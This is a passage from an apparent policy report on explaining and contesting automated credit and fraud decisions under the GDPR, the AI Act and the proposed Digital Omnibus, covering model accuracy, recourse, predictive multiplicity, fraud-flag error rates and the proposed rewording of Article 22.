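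Other studies found larger gaps between boosted trees and logistic regression. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods in which ensembles, which combine many models, gained 3 to 5 percentage points of AUC. The benchmark predates the explainable boosting machine, so its results apply more to traditional scorecards than to today's best interpretable models.

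How much better a complex model performs also depends on the measure used. Melsom and de Lange (2022) compared boosted trees with an industry-standard logistic regression. The trees' AUC was only 1% higher, but they did 19% better on a measure that focuses on how well a model identifies the rare defaulters.

Two fraud models can tie on AUC and still differ in ways that matter to a bank. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a European retail bank that uses boosted trees to score about 4.2 million card payments a day. About 0.08% of them, or 3,400 a day, are fraudulent. If a simpler model's detection rate were one percentage point lower, the bank would miss about 34 more frauds a day, or 12,000 a year. The AUC figures for the European card data cannot rule out a gap of that size, because AUC averages over all possible thresholds, including many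 that would block far too many honest payments.

On tables of features, then, Rudin's claim holds up well for additive models and less well for plain logistic regression.

### Accuracy on raw transactions

An analyst has to turn a customer's transaction history into a table of meaningful features, for example by calculating average monthly spending. A transformer can process the transactions themselves, and deep networks have their clearest advantage with this kind of data.

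*Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) describes how the Brazilian bank Nubank tested this. The bank wanted to predict which customers would be 65 days late on a payment six months later. Its existing model used boosted trees and 291 inputs, including credit agency scores and spending averages. A deep network with the same inputs had an AUC only 0.08% higher. When the researchers added a transformer that processed the raw transactions, the improvement rose to 1.25%.

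Many of the 291 inputs were already based on transactions, so the gain came from patterns the bank's analysts had not captured. Nubank says the gain was about three times the usual improvement from a successful new model, and it now uses the system for credit decisions on more than 100 million customers.

By a rough calculation, the transformer's 1.25% gain in AUC could let a lender approve about 1,200 more people who would repay, out of 100,000 applicants. Nubank does not publish its AUC, so the calculation assumes that the trees scored 75%, which would put the transformer at 75.9%. It also assumes that 10,000 of the applicants would default, that the lender sets its threshold to refuse 6,000 of those, and that the risk scores of defaulters and repayers follow bell curves of equal width. The trees would then also refuse about 21,800 people who would have repaid, and the transformer about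 20,600.

Nubank compared the transformer with boosted trees, not with an interpretable model. Switching from the transformer to an additive model might reduce performance about as much as switching to boosted trees, since additive models and boosted trees performed similarly on Lending Club's loans, but that is an inference from one dataset.

Switching to interpretable models may reduce performance more in fraud detection than in credit scoring. Ant's payment fraud model got most of its performance from event histories and links between users, and it did far worse with tabular data alone. But Ant compared only versions of one neural network, so an interpretable model with well-designed features might lose less performance.

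Rudin answers that an interpretable model might find the same patterns if they matter enough. Developers could study what a transformer has learned and turn it into named features. Nubank's experience suggests this is difficult, since its analysts had already built features from transactions and still missed something.

Putting a readable model on top of the network does not make its decisions explainable. In one test, Ostroukhov and colleagues froze Revolut's transformer and fitted only a linear model to the vector it produced for each account. For credit, also adjusting some of the network's own weights improved the largest version's AUC by just 1.5%. So a logistic regression can make the final prediction with little loss, but its inputs are hundreds of numbers whose meaning nobody knows.

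### Readable models with too many inputs

An additive model with 87 inputs has 87 curves, more than anyone can keep in mind at once. If the developer also allows terms that combine two inputs, there are 3,741 possible pairs. An expert could examine any one curve or pair but would struggle to picture how they all work together. This is a bigger problem for staff and supervisors who have to judge the whole model than for a refused customer, who needs only the few terms that counted most against them.

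Individual terms can also be puzzling. In the model that Schwartz and colleagues built, the separate curves for income and loan size looked sensible, but the pair term for the two implied that people with high incomes and small loans were more likely to default than people with low incomes and large loans. A lender that gave the pair term as a reason would have to defend a claim that contradicts basic financial sense. But the researchers could see the problem and remove the term, which is much harder with a deep network.

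They also ranked the inputs by Shapley values and built additive models from only the highest-ranked ones. Performance barely improved beyond ten inputs, and adding up to nine terms for pairs of inputs raised the performance measures by at most 0.4%, so most of the complexity was unnecessary. Post-hoc methods can therefore help a lender design an interpretable model, even if it never shows customers the results. But Lending Club's data contained no transaction histories, so the study does not show that ten inputs would be enough for a bank like Nubank.

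### Who loses when a lender simplifies its model

Bauer, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Institutionalizing Explainability in Credit Scoring*, warn that unpredictable disclosure duties lead lenders to simplify their models defensively. They expect lenders to misprice loans as a result and to approve fewer people whom a complex model could have identified as reliable. They are particularly concerned about borrowers with little credit history, because transaction data may be the only good evidence that these borrowers can repay.

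This objection is serious, because a clear explanation does little for someone who was wrongly refused a loan. But Bauer and colleagues do not measure the effect. The banks that Singh and colleagues studied reported that AI let them lend more and reduced defaults, but they had difficulty quantifying the financial benefits. Opaque models can also deny people loans because of mistakes that would have been visible in an interpretable model.

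Hybrid models, which add a more flexible part to an interpretable core, are a possible compromise. One version, penalised logistic tree regression, adds yes-or-no rules from very small trees to a logistic regression. A rule might be "income below €20,000 and card use above 80%", which a lender could state in a letter. In Schwartz and colleagues' tests, however, this method was less accurate than both boosted trees and the explainable boosting machine.

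### Whether the law requires an interpretable model

The laws described above require explanations or reasons, but none requires a particular type of model, such as one people can read. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to help the organisations that use them interpret the output, but it does not ban deep networks. None of these laws contains either of Rudin's proposed rules.

Rudin complained in 2018 that the GDPR required only an explanation and left unclear whether it had to be accurate or complete. The CJEU's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet* has since narrowed this loophole by requiring companies to explain the procedure they actually applied. If a lender cannot show that its post-hoc explanations meet that standard, switching to an interpretable model may be the safest way to comply. The lender would still have to explain its reasons in words, because the CJEU does not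 accept a formula alone, even a short one, as an explanation.

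## The view that people need grounds to contest a decision

Supporters of a third view argue that the right to contest a decision is worth little unless people also get evidence they could use to overturn it. If a lender refuses someone a loan by mistake, the applicant could learn how the lender reached its decision from a good post-hoc explanation or a scorecard that anyone can read, but might not learn that the decision was wrong.

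### Recourse and contestability

Advice on recourse is meant for applicants who were correctly refused, whereas an applicant who contests a refusal claims that it was wrong. For the applicant with high card use and a recent change of address, advice to pay down the card is useful if the balance is real but useless if the lender has someone else's balance on file.

Recourse and challenging a decision also require different information. Huang and Grote point out that recourse depends on things people can change, such as debt, while a challenge often depends on things they cannot, such as ethnic origin or sex. So one counterfactual will rarely serve both purposes. Lenders also have less reason to help with a challenge than with recourse, and they can choose which counterfactual to report.

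Advice on how to get a refusal reversed can stop working when the lender changes its model. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of an applicant who must raise their credit score by 50 points, which may take months. By then the lender may have a new model under which the applicant is still refused. Lenders can give more cautious advice that would still work under most possible replacement models. But in tests on 39 datasets, including Taiwanese card defaults and home-equity credit lines, they found that such advice pushes people towards the behaviour of the majority and widens disparities between groups. They suggest that a lender choosing between equally good new models should prefer one under which its earlier advice still works.

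### What counts as a wrong decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define two ways in which a decision can be correct. A normatively correct decision gives the loan to someone who will repay and refuses someone who will not. Since nobody can know this in advance, they add a weaker standard. An epistemically correct decision approves the applicant exactly when

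p(x) > τ

Here x is the applicant's true data, p(x) is the true probability that someone with those data repays, and τ is the lowest probability the lender accepts. In practice, the lender has only a model's estimate of p and the data it has on file, and either may be wrong.

Suppose the approval threshold τ is 88% and an applicant's true probability of repaying is 92%. Approving the loan is epistemically correct, even if the applicant later loses their job and defaults. A lender that refuses because its model estimates 80% is epistemically wrong, even if the refusal happens to save it money.

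Both standards rest on the lender's own aims. An applicant who thinks the threshold is too strict, or that the model discriminates, needs a different argument. Freiesleben and colleagues accept this limit because most disputes never reach a court, and a lender is more likely to give way to an argument based on its own principles. But nobody can observe p(x) for one person, so an applicant can only offer evidence about it.

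### Why an explanation rarely proves the refusal wrong

Applicants might find errors by comparing an explanation with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example from a well-known dataset of 1,000 German loans. Their decision tree refused someone who had asked for 1,344, but would have approved 1,382. This is excellent advice for recourse, since the applicant need only ask for 38 more. The difference also suggests an error, because a larger loan should not be safer than a smaller one. But the error could be the approval at 1,382, in which case the lender should refuse both amounts.

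LIME's simplified model showed the same oddity by giving the loan amount a positive weight, but this is even weaker evidence that the refusal was wrong. If the estimated chance of repayment rises from 60% to 62% as the loan grows, the model is wrong somewhere, but a lender that requires 88% would still be right to refuse.

A third method, Anchors, looks for conditions that are enough to produce the result regardless of the applicant's other data. In the German data, one rule combined the state of the current account with a loan term above 31.5 months. An applicant might reply that good savings should outweigh a long loan term. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that this conflict, too, shows only that the model is wrong about someone similar.

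That conclusion is less convincing for Anchors than for the other methods. The person in the counterexample behind it does not meet the conditions of the common-sense rule. If an applicant did meet them, and the rule was sufficient for approval, the refusal itself would be wrong.

The tree that refused the smaller loan was also a poor model. It was right in 68% of test cases, while approving every applicant would have been right in about 70%. A competent lender's model should produce fewer absurd results, and the lender can prevent this one by constraining how the estimate responds to the loan amount. The logical point still holds for better models.

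Huang and Grote are also pessimistic about counterfactuals, but they make an exception for discrimination. If a lender would have approved the same person had they been white, that alone can justify demanding a reversal, even if a smaller change would also have led to approval. Finding such a counterfactual may take many attempts. A model might treat applicants differently only if they are both women and non-white, so someone has to test combinations as well as single characteristics. With five yes-or-no characteristics, there are 31 possibilities to test.

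### Three grounds for reversing a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that three kinds of evidence can justify a reversal: wrong input data, overlooked evidence and predictive multiplicity.

Wrong data are the simplest ground for contesting a decision. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debt relative to her income. If the corrected figure would have led to approval, the bank can defend its refusal only by doubting its own model. A counterfactual about her debt might reveal the mistake, but the bank could truthfully send her one about something else instead. Showing Aisha her file is cheaper and more reliable. Freiesleben and colleagues would also let her enter the corrected figure into the model and see the result.

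Overlooked evidence consists of facts that the model does not take as input. Suppose an applicant's card debt is high because they paid for a business trip that their employer has agreed to reimburse. The network may have correctly estimated the risk for people with that much card debt, but most of them are not waiting for a reimbursement. The applicant has to persuade someone at the lender that the reimbursement matters, because the lender has no model that includes it.

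Freiesleben and colleagues support this ground with a theorem that better-informed decisions contain no more errors on average. The proof works if the lender's threshold is 50%, but it can fail at the thresholds that lenders use. Suppose a lender accepts default risks of up to 12%, and 200 applicants each have an estimated risk of 10%. It approves them all, and 20 default. New evidence then shows that half have a risk of 5% and half a risk of 15%. The lender now refuses the riskier 100, of whom 85 would have repaid, and approves the other 100, of whom 5 default. Wrong decisions rise from 20 to 90, although the lender probably earns more.

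The theorem is therefore a poor argument for collecting more data about everyone. Applicants are much safer if the lender considers extra evidence only when a refused applicant volunteers it, since that person has already lost the loan.

Predictive multiplicity is the most contentious ground. Suppose a lender trains 100 equally accurate networks that differ only in their random starting weights and the sample of past loans. Seventy put an applicant's risk above the cut-off for refusal, 30 put it below, and the lender happens to use one of the 70. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier researchers who called this a "crisis of justifiability", because the lender cannot easily say why it used a model that refuses the applicant.

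Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the probability of an epistemically wrong decision here is at least 30%, the smaller of the two shares. This is the probability that a randomly chosen network misjudges the applicant, not the probability that this particular refusal was wrong. If refusal is correct, the mistaken networks are the 30 that would have approved. The split shows that the lender's method is unreliable for this person, but not which decision is right.

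### How often equally accurate models disagree

Researchers measure disagreement in several ways. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose the conflict ratio, the share of models on the minority side. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, use self-consistency, the probability that two randomly chosen models agree. If n₁ models approve and n₀ refuse, with n models in total, then

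conflict ratio = min(n₀, n₁) / n

self-consistency = 1 − 2n₀n₁ / (n(n − 1))

For the applicant with 70 refusals and 30 approvals, the conflict ratio is 0.30 and self-consistency is about 58%. A third measure, ambiguity, is the share of all people for whom at least one model disagrees with another.

The clearest figures come from outside lending. On data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, Frohnapfel and colleagues found an ambiguity of 48% with 500 decision trees. A method that finds every sufficiently accurate tree of a simple kind produced more than two million trees and an ambiguity of 52%. Cooper and colleagues found that predictions for nearly a quarter of the people in the COMPAS data were essentially arbitrary, with a self-consistency of about 50%. On another common dataset, most people had a self-consistency above 90%. These rates vary too much between tasks to apply to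 loans.

If two models each refuse the quarter of applicants they score as riskiest, and their scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.95, they would disagree about roughly 8% of applicants. Each would approve about one in six of the people the other refuses. With a correlation of 0.99, they would disagree about roughly 3.6% of applicants. The correlations are assumed, but a lender could measure its own rate of disagreement by retraining its model.

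Interpretable models have the same problem. Cooper and colleagues trained 100 logistic regressions on different samples of the COMPAS data, and the models' predictions for one defendant split almost evenly. George, Needell and Ustun (2025) explain one reason in *Observational Multiplicity*. Whether a borrower with a 12% risk defaults is partly luck, and the training data record only one outcome. If a few illnesses or redundancies had happened to other borrowers, the same method would have produced a different scorecard. A rejected applicant could read every point on the actual scorecard and still not know that they would have got the loan under the other one.

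### Whether disagreement obliges the lender to approve

Requiring a lender to approve anyone whom some equally accurate model would approve is unworkable. Adding models can create disagreements but not remove them, so the number of approvals would depend on how many models the lender trained. The rule would also help only refused applicants. Another model would have refused some of the approved applicants, but they have no reason to complain.

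Disagreement between models is a better reason for a review, and the value of the review depends on how far apart their estimates are. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) proposes reporting the range of risks that competing models assign to a person. The lender from the first chapter gains €80 from a repaid loan, loses €600 on a default and breaks even at a risk of just under 12%. Suppose half its models estimate an applicant's risk at 11% and half at 13%, and each figure is equally likely to be right. Lending at a true risk of 11% would earn about €5 on average, so finding out which figure is correct is worth less than €3 to the lender.

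Now suppose half the models estimate the risk at 4% and half at 20%. The average is the same, so the lender still refuses. But lending at a true risk of 4% would earn about €53, which makes a conclusive review worth about €26. If a review costs €20 in staff time, it pays for itself in this case but not in the first. The applicant's interest in the loan is a further reason to review, equally strong in both cases.

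Huang and Grote's account fits this result well. They distinguish evidence sufficient to trigger a review from evidence sufficient to overturn a decision, and they require only the first for contestability. Freiesleben and colleagues seek evidence that should lead to a reversal. Wrong data can provide such evidence if the corrected data produce an approval. Predictive multiplicity is usually enough only to trigger a review.

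Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) warn in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* that models can agree and all be wrong, for example if they share a fault in the training data. A lender might therefore discourage a justified challenge by telling a refused applicant that all 100 models agreed.

*Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) cites Creel and Hellman's argument that an employer's idiosyncratic criteria do little harm because applicants can try many other jobs. The same argument is reasonable for loans if lenders use different models. It is much weaker if most lenders rely on the same agency's score, since one arbitrary result can then affect an applicant at many banks.

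### How much of this evidence the GDPR already provides

Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably gives people rights to all three kinds of evidence. The case is strongest for evidence of wrong data, because people can already see their data and have them corrected. The right to test alternative values is less certain. The CJEU suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet* that a company could explain how a variation in the data would have changed the result, but did not say that people could choose the variations.

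For overlooked evidence, they rely on the right under Article 22(3) to express a point of view. The text supports a right to submit the employer's letter about the refund. But it sets no rule for how much weight the lender must give the letter, so the value of this right depends on who hears the challenge.

The argument is weakest for predictive multiplicity. Freiesleben and colleagues treat disagreement between models as part of a proper explanation and cite recital 71, which calls for appropriate statistical procedures and a low risk of error. But the CJEU requires companies to explain the procedure they "actually applied", and 99 networks that the lender never used are not part of that procedure. A data protection authority might have more success using the recital to argue that a method whose results depend on random starting weights is not appropriate for applicants on whom the models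 are evenly split.

Frohnapfel and colleagues find a second possible basis in the AI Act, which requires developers of high-risk systems to document accuracy for "specific persons". They recommend that developers give banks a tool to calculate each applicant's conflict ratio, and that banks involve a person when the ratio is high. They acknowledge that this exceeds a bank's present duties. The act refers to "specific persons or groups of persons", so a developer could argue that figures for groups are enough. Even on their reading, the information would go to the bank, not the applicant. These duties also do not apply to credit scoring until December 2027.

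### Górski's demand for a justification

Górski, who calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", has the same complaint. Freiesleben and colleagues want applicants to get evidence they can use to build a case, but Górski wants the lender to make its case first, by setting out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument that connects them to the refusal.

Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they justify it. A judge need not describe the brain activity behind a ruling but must give reasons that a higher court can examine, and cannot merely report that an expert reached a certain conclusion. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a score should likewise have to say why the score supports a refusal. He cites guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, under which a company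 should explain why the categories of data it uses are pertinent and why the resulting profile is relevant to the decision.

A lender may not be able to justify a statistical correlation in this way, because an applicant could object that other people's defaults are no reason to refuse them. That objection would also rule out almost any other forecast, including a loan officer's, since they all generalise from other borrowers. It is more useful to ask whether the pattern is real and whether the lender is allowed to use it.

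The lender can answer the factual question about high card use combined with a recent move without examining the network's internal workings. If about 35% of past borrowers with both factors defaulted, the lender has good evidence for its estimate. It must then show that the Consumer Credit Directive permits it to use the data, which is easier for card use than for an address change.

This becomes much harder when a transformer's estimate depends on thousands of transactions. There may be no group of past borrowers similar enough to compare, in which case the lender can say only that the model predicts well overall. Huang and Grote would say this justifies the model but not the individual decision. Górski's comparison with expert evidence implies that it is not enough to justify a refusal.

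A justification can also mislead as much as a bad explanation. If it need not describe how the model reached its result, a lender could find respectable reasons for any refusal. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications, which would make such reasons easier to produce, though he notes that these models invent facts and proposes adding logical rules to control them. A better safeguard might follow the practice of higher courts, which usually overturn a judgment when they reject the reasons for it. Similarly, an applicant who refutes a lender's reasons would get a new decision instead of a new set of reasons.

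### What it would cost

Showing people their data and accepting extra documents require little new technology, though staff have to read what people send. Measuring disagreement between models takes more computing, but probably doesn't require thousands of models. In one of Frohnapfel and colleagues' tests on artificial data, 200 models trained on different samples were enough to detect most of the conflicts found with a much larger set.

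A lender could hardly retrain a network like Revolut's 200 times, but it could repeat the final stage of training, which adjusts only a small share of the weights. Banerjee and colleagues tested a similar approach by adapting large language models to tables of data. They found that checking fairly small sets of models caught many more errors than checking a single model, and sent only moderately more cases to experts. A lender that repeated only the final stage would still miss any disagreement between models that arises earlier in training.

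If applicants can query the model enough times, someone could also reconstruct it or infer other people's data, so Huang and Grote would limit the number of queries. They would provide case workers to help people choose their questions, since most applicants do not know which facts might support a challenge. This is probably the most expensive of the proposals, and they leave open how much cost is acceptable. Freiesleben and colleagues reply to such concerns that it may be questionable whether a lender should automate a decision at all if it cannot give people enough information to contest it.

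## The view that fraud checks and routine decisions need lighter rules

Payment firms argue that a fraud check cannot work like a loan decision. They say the model has to act before an employee could open the case, there are too many cases for staff to examine, and a fraudster who learns why one payment failed may get the next one through. Some business groups and governments argue more broadly that data protection law should require less of companies whenever processing is routine or low-risk.

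### The case in the industry's terms

EU law requires some payments to move too fast for human review. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer instant transfers, which must reach the recipient within ten seconds at any time of day. A fraudster can move the money on once it arrives, so banks need automated checks to protect customers from theft without missing the deadline.

The second difficulty is the volume of payments. If an employee needed ten minutes to examine each one, a firm that handles a million payments a day would need about 22,000 people to review them all.

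The broader argument for lighter rules came up in the negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission says will simplify EU data law. In the Council of the EU's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026), Germany asks for small and medium-sized companies and low-risk processing to be exempt from the GDPR as far as the EU treaties and international law allow. The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise (Svenskt Näringsliv) complains in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the package has taken a step in entirely the wrong direction. According to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), reform became necessary because regulators read the GDPR in a "maximalist" way.

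Germany's proposal would probably do little for fraud detection at large banks, because they are not small companies and would struggle to show that profiling millions of customers is low-risk. The argument from speed is convincing only for the first decision, and does not justify leaving a customer whose account has been closed for a month without a review. Even the first decision can sometimes wait. Since October 2024, UK law has let banks hold an outgoing payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

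### How many fraud flags are right

Suppose that 0.1% of a million payments are fraudulent. A model catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest payments.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,795 | 994,205 | 1,000,000 |

Only 800 of the 5,795 flags are right, or about 14%. In general, the share of correct flags is

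rq / (rq + f(1 − q))

where q is the share of payments that are fraudulent, r the share of frauds that the model catches and f the share of honest payments that it wrongly flags. Catching more fraud hardly helps. A model that caught all 1,000 frauds would still be right only 17% of the time. For half the flags to be right, the firm would have to cut f from 0.5% to 0.08%.

Published estimates are similar. *Solving the "False Positives" Problem in Fraud Prediction* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2018) cites industry estimates that one in five flagged payments is fraudulent and that about one in six customers had a valid payment declined in the past year. The second estimate suggests that the example's false-flag rate of 0.5% is too high for ordinary card payments. At that rate, someone who made 300 payments a year would have a 78% chance of at least one false flag, while a one-in-six chance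 corresponds to a rate of about 0.06%. But card fraud is also rarer than in the example. With the European average of 0.015% and a false-flag rate of 0.06%, about 16% of flags would be right, close to the published one in five. This is only a rough check, because it treats every false flag as a declined payment and spreads the flags evenly over customers.

Better models produce fewer false positives, but not few enough to make a flag reliable on its own. Wedge and colleagues added features describing how each card was normally used and reduced false positives by 54% on 1.85 million payments from a large bank. In the example, the same reduction would raise the share of correct flags from 14% to 26%.

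Whether 14% is good enough depends on what the firm does next. If a missed fraud costs L and a mistaken intervention costs an honest customer c, intervening does more good than harm when the probability of fraud exceeds c / (L + c). Suppose a fraud costs €100 and a mistakenly blocked payment costs the customer €5. Blocking is then worthwhile above a probability of about 5%, so the flag is sufficient. If closing an account prevents €1,000 of fraud but costs an honest customer €2,000, the firm should be at least 67% sure, and the 14% from a single flag is far below that.

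The calculation also weakens the argument that there are too many flags for human review. Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people human intervention when they ask for it, so the firm would not have to review all 5,795 flags, which would take about 130 people a day at ten minutes each. If 2% of the wrongly flagged customers asked, the firm would have about 100 cases and need two or three reviewers, rising to about 22 reviewers if 20% asked. Those shares are assumptions, but a firm that processes a million payments a day could afford either number of reviewers.

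### When a fraud flag has a similarly significant effect

Under the European data protection authorities' guidelines, a company judging whether a fraud decision is serious enough for Article 22 should consider whether it significantly affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether the effect is prolonged or permanent, and whether it leads to exclusion or discrimination.

A declined card payment normally has too small an effect to fall under Article 22, but circumstances can change that. Someone may lose a flat, for example, if a transfer is blocked on the day the deposit is due. A customer whose card is declined every week for the same reason could argue that the firm has in effect made one lasting decision, although Article 22 has no rule for how to treat a series of small ones.

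Closing a bank account usually counts as a significant effect under Article 22 of the GDPR, since people need an account to receive wages and pay rent. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view of losing access to work when it applied Article 22 to Uber's deactivation of drivers suspected of fraud.

An entry in a fraud register can do more damage than the decision that led to it, because other firms act on the entry. Cifas, which runs the main British register, keeps most entries for six years. It tells its members not to refuse an application solely because of an entry, so a member that follows this rule should not be making a solely automated decision. The Dutch tax authority was much less careful with its list of suspected fraudsters, which covered more than 270,000 people. Some of them could not get a payment plan for their debts and did not know why. The Dutch data protection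 authority fined the tax authority €3.7 million in 2022.

### What payment and money-laundering law authorise

Recital 71 of the GDPR supports automated fraud monitoring only where EU or national law "expressly" authorises it. Under Recital 47, preventing fraud is a legitimate interest, which gives a company grounds to process personal data but not to make a significant decision without human involvement.

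The EU's technical standards for payments come closest to an authorisation. They require payment firms to monitor transactions for signs of fraud, including stolen credentials, known fraud patterns, malware and unusual amounts. But they do not expressly allow significant decisions without human involvement, and they give customers no right to contest one. A bank that closes accounts automatically would therefore be unwise to rely on them. The contract exception suits checks on a customer's payments better, but it does not help the operator of a fraud register, which normally has no contract with the people listed.

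The standards also give firms a reason to flag too many payments. A firm can skip the second security step on an online card payment of up to €100 if its fraud rate is at most 0.13%, and on one of up to €500 if the rate is at most 0.01%. Blocking more payments helps a firm stay within these limits, and wrongly blocked payments do not count against it.

Money-laundering law often forbids a bank from explaining its decision. A bank that reports a suspicion to the authorities must not tell the customer about the report or any investigation. This rule on "tipping off" can cover fraud, because the proceeds of a scam are criminal property. The rule doesn't stop a bank from explaining a block to a customer it doesn't suspect, such as one whose card was used by a thief. But if stolen money arrived in the customer's account, the bank may have to close the account and say almost nothing.

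From July 2027, a new EU regulation on money laundering will expressly permit automated decisions, including those made with AI. It requires meaningful human intervention before a firm refuses or ends a business relationship because of such a decision, and it lets customers obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a report of suspicion. EU legislators therefore did not accept that fighting crime requires closing accounts without human involvement. The requirement for human intervention does not extend to every payment an existing customer makes, and the argument that checks must be fast is convincing for such payments.

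| Event | Similarly significant effect | What EU payment law requires the firm to tell the customer |
|---|---|---|
| One payment refused | Usually not | That it refused the payment and, if possible, why, unless another law forbids this |
| Card blocked | Depends on how long and what else the customer can use | That it blocked the card and why, at the latest immediately afterwards, unless security reasons or another law prevent this |
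| Account closed | Usually | Written reasons for a basic account, unless national security, public policy or money-laundering law prevents this; for other accounts, mainly advance notice |
| Entry in a fraud register | Usually | Nothing specific; the customer depends on the GDPR's rights to information and access |

### Whether reasons help fraudsters

People do exploit a rule once they know it. Camacho and Conover, in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), studied a poverty score that Colombia used to allocate welfare. After local officials received the formula, many households suddenly had scores just on the eligible side of the threshold. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight describe an experiment in Kenya with an app that imitated digital lending by paying people according to how they used their phones. Participants who learned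 the rule changed their behaviour to earn more. The researchers also designed rules that accounted for how hard each behaviour was to fake, and these worked better than standard rules when people knew how they were being scored.

Both studies concern people who learned how a score worked, whereas a customer with a blocked payment would learn only one or two reasons for the block. The studies are therefore good evidence against publishing weights and thresholds but weak evidence against giving individual reasons. The Kenyan result also suggests that the danger of disclosing an input depends on how easily people can change it. For example, a fraudster can change the amount of a payment at once but cannot quickly acquire a five-year-old account.

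Fraudsters also learn from the decisions themselves. In the sequence that Han and colleagues reproduced from Ant's payments, the user got through on the third attempt in two minutes, without any explanation. If a firm blocks payments above some fixed amount between €0 and €1,280, a fraudster could find the limit to within €10 in seven attempts by halving the range each time. Secrecy does not keep the limit hidden, but it is still useful because it slows the fraudster down. With each failed attempt, the fraudster may lose a stolen card and the firm gets another warning.

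### Whether explanations let rivals copy a model

A model is easiest to copy when it is simple and returns exact probabilities. A logistic regression with k inputs has k weights and a constant, or k + 1 unknowns. Each exact probability gives one equation, so thirteen well-chosen queries are enough to recover a model with twelve inputs. Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) that such attacks worked on commercial services. They used 1,150 queries to recover an exact equivalent of a decision tree trained on German loan data.

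Explanations can make it faster to copy a model. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli et al., 2019) studies explanations that give the effect of a small change in each input. One such explanation reveals all the weights of a linear model, and copying a simple neural network takes far fewer queries with these explanations than with predictions alone.

Both attacks require the attacker to choose the inputs and query the model repeatedly. A refused applicant gets one answer about their own data, usually in rounded figures or words. A rival bank would have to recruit many applicants, and even then it would learn little about a transformer that processes thousands of transactions per customer. The risk is greater if a company lets anyone test alternatives online, but the company can limit the number of queries, as Huang and Grote propose, and restrict the tool to verified customers.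 SCHUFA now shows people a score that adds up twelve criteria, so at least one large agency accepts some disclosure of its method.

### Partial and delayed reasons

A firm can often give a useful reason by referring to facts that the customer already knows. A notice might read:

> We blocked your payment of €640 because it came from a device you had not used before and followed two failed attempts. If you made this payment, you can confirm it in your app. You can also ask an employee to review the block.

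An honest customer who has just bought a phone learns from this notice how to resolve the problem. A thief learns little, because the thief already knows that the device is new and that two attempts failed, and the notice omits how the firm recognises devices and how many failures trigger a block. Sending the notice only to a verified contact address would further reduce the risk of helping a thief.

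Delaying an explanation can also protect a fraud investigation. The GDPR gives companies a month to answer an access request, and two more if the request is complex, and by then a particular fraud pattern may be out of date. Someone who cannot pay their rent can't wait that long, so a firm that delays the full reasons should still offer a review immediately.

Partial reasons work least well when a person is flagged because of somebody else's behaviour. Ant's model uses links between users, so it might flag a person for sharing a device or an address with a fraudster. "Links to a suspicious account" is too vague for that person to contest, but naming the account would disclose someone else's data and might warn an actual accomplice. In such cases, the trade-secret procedure from *Dun & Bradstreet* is better than giving no reasons, because an authority or a court sees the full reasons and decides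 how much to tell the person.

### The proposal to reword Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR currently gives people a right not to be subject to certain solely automated decisions, with three exceptions. The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, would instead allow these decisions "only where" one of the same three conditions applies. It would also let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken the decision. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's version of the article.

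European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil society organisations, objects to both changes. EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* argues that the proposal turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. It warns that automation could become the default in credit, employment and access to services, and that human intervention might then become a formality. EDRi also says the package would mostly benefit companies with extensive data operations, not the small firms it is supposed to help.

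The objection to the "only where" wording is partly about emphasis, since a rule that allows something only under three conditions still forbids it in all other cases. But courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly, and the Commission's text removes the right. The change to the contract exception matters more in practice. Under the proposal, the possibility of using a loan officer would no longer count against a lender that calls automation necessary. The accompanying recital 38 would require the company to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated systems, so it would compare models with each other rather than with a human.

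The Commission's amendment to Article 22 would mainly remove a legal doubt about fraud checks, since no employee could assess an instant payment in time anyway. It would actually loosen the rules for loans and account closures, which can wait for an employee's review. The amendment replaces only the article's first two paragraphs, so people would keep their rights to human intervention in a decision based on a contract and to contest it.

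The Council of the EU, where the member states negotiate, first dropped the change and then restored part of it. In March 2026, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) welcomed a first compromise text that no longer weakened Article 22, but still called on legislators to reject the whole package. According to the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note of 17 April, the new version kept the prohibition, the reference to a right and the three exceptions, and included the looser reading of contractual necessity only in recital 38.

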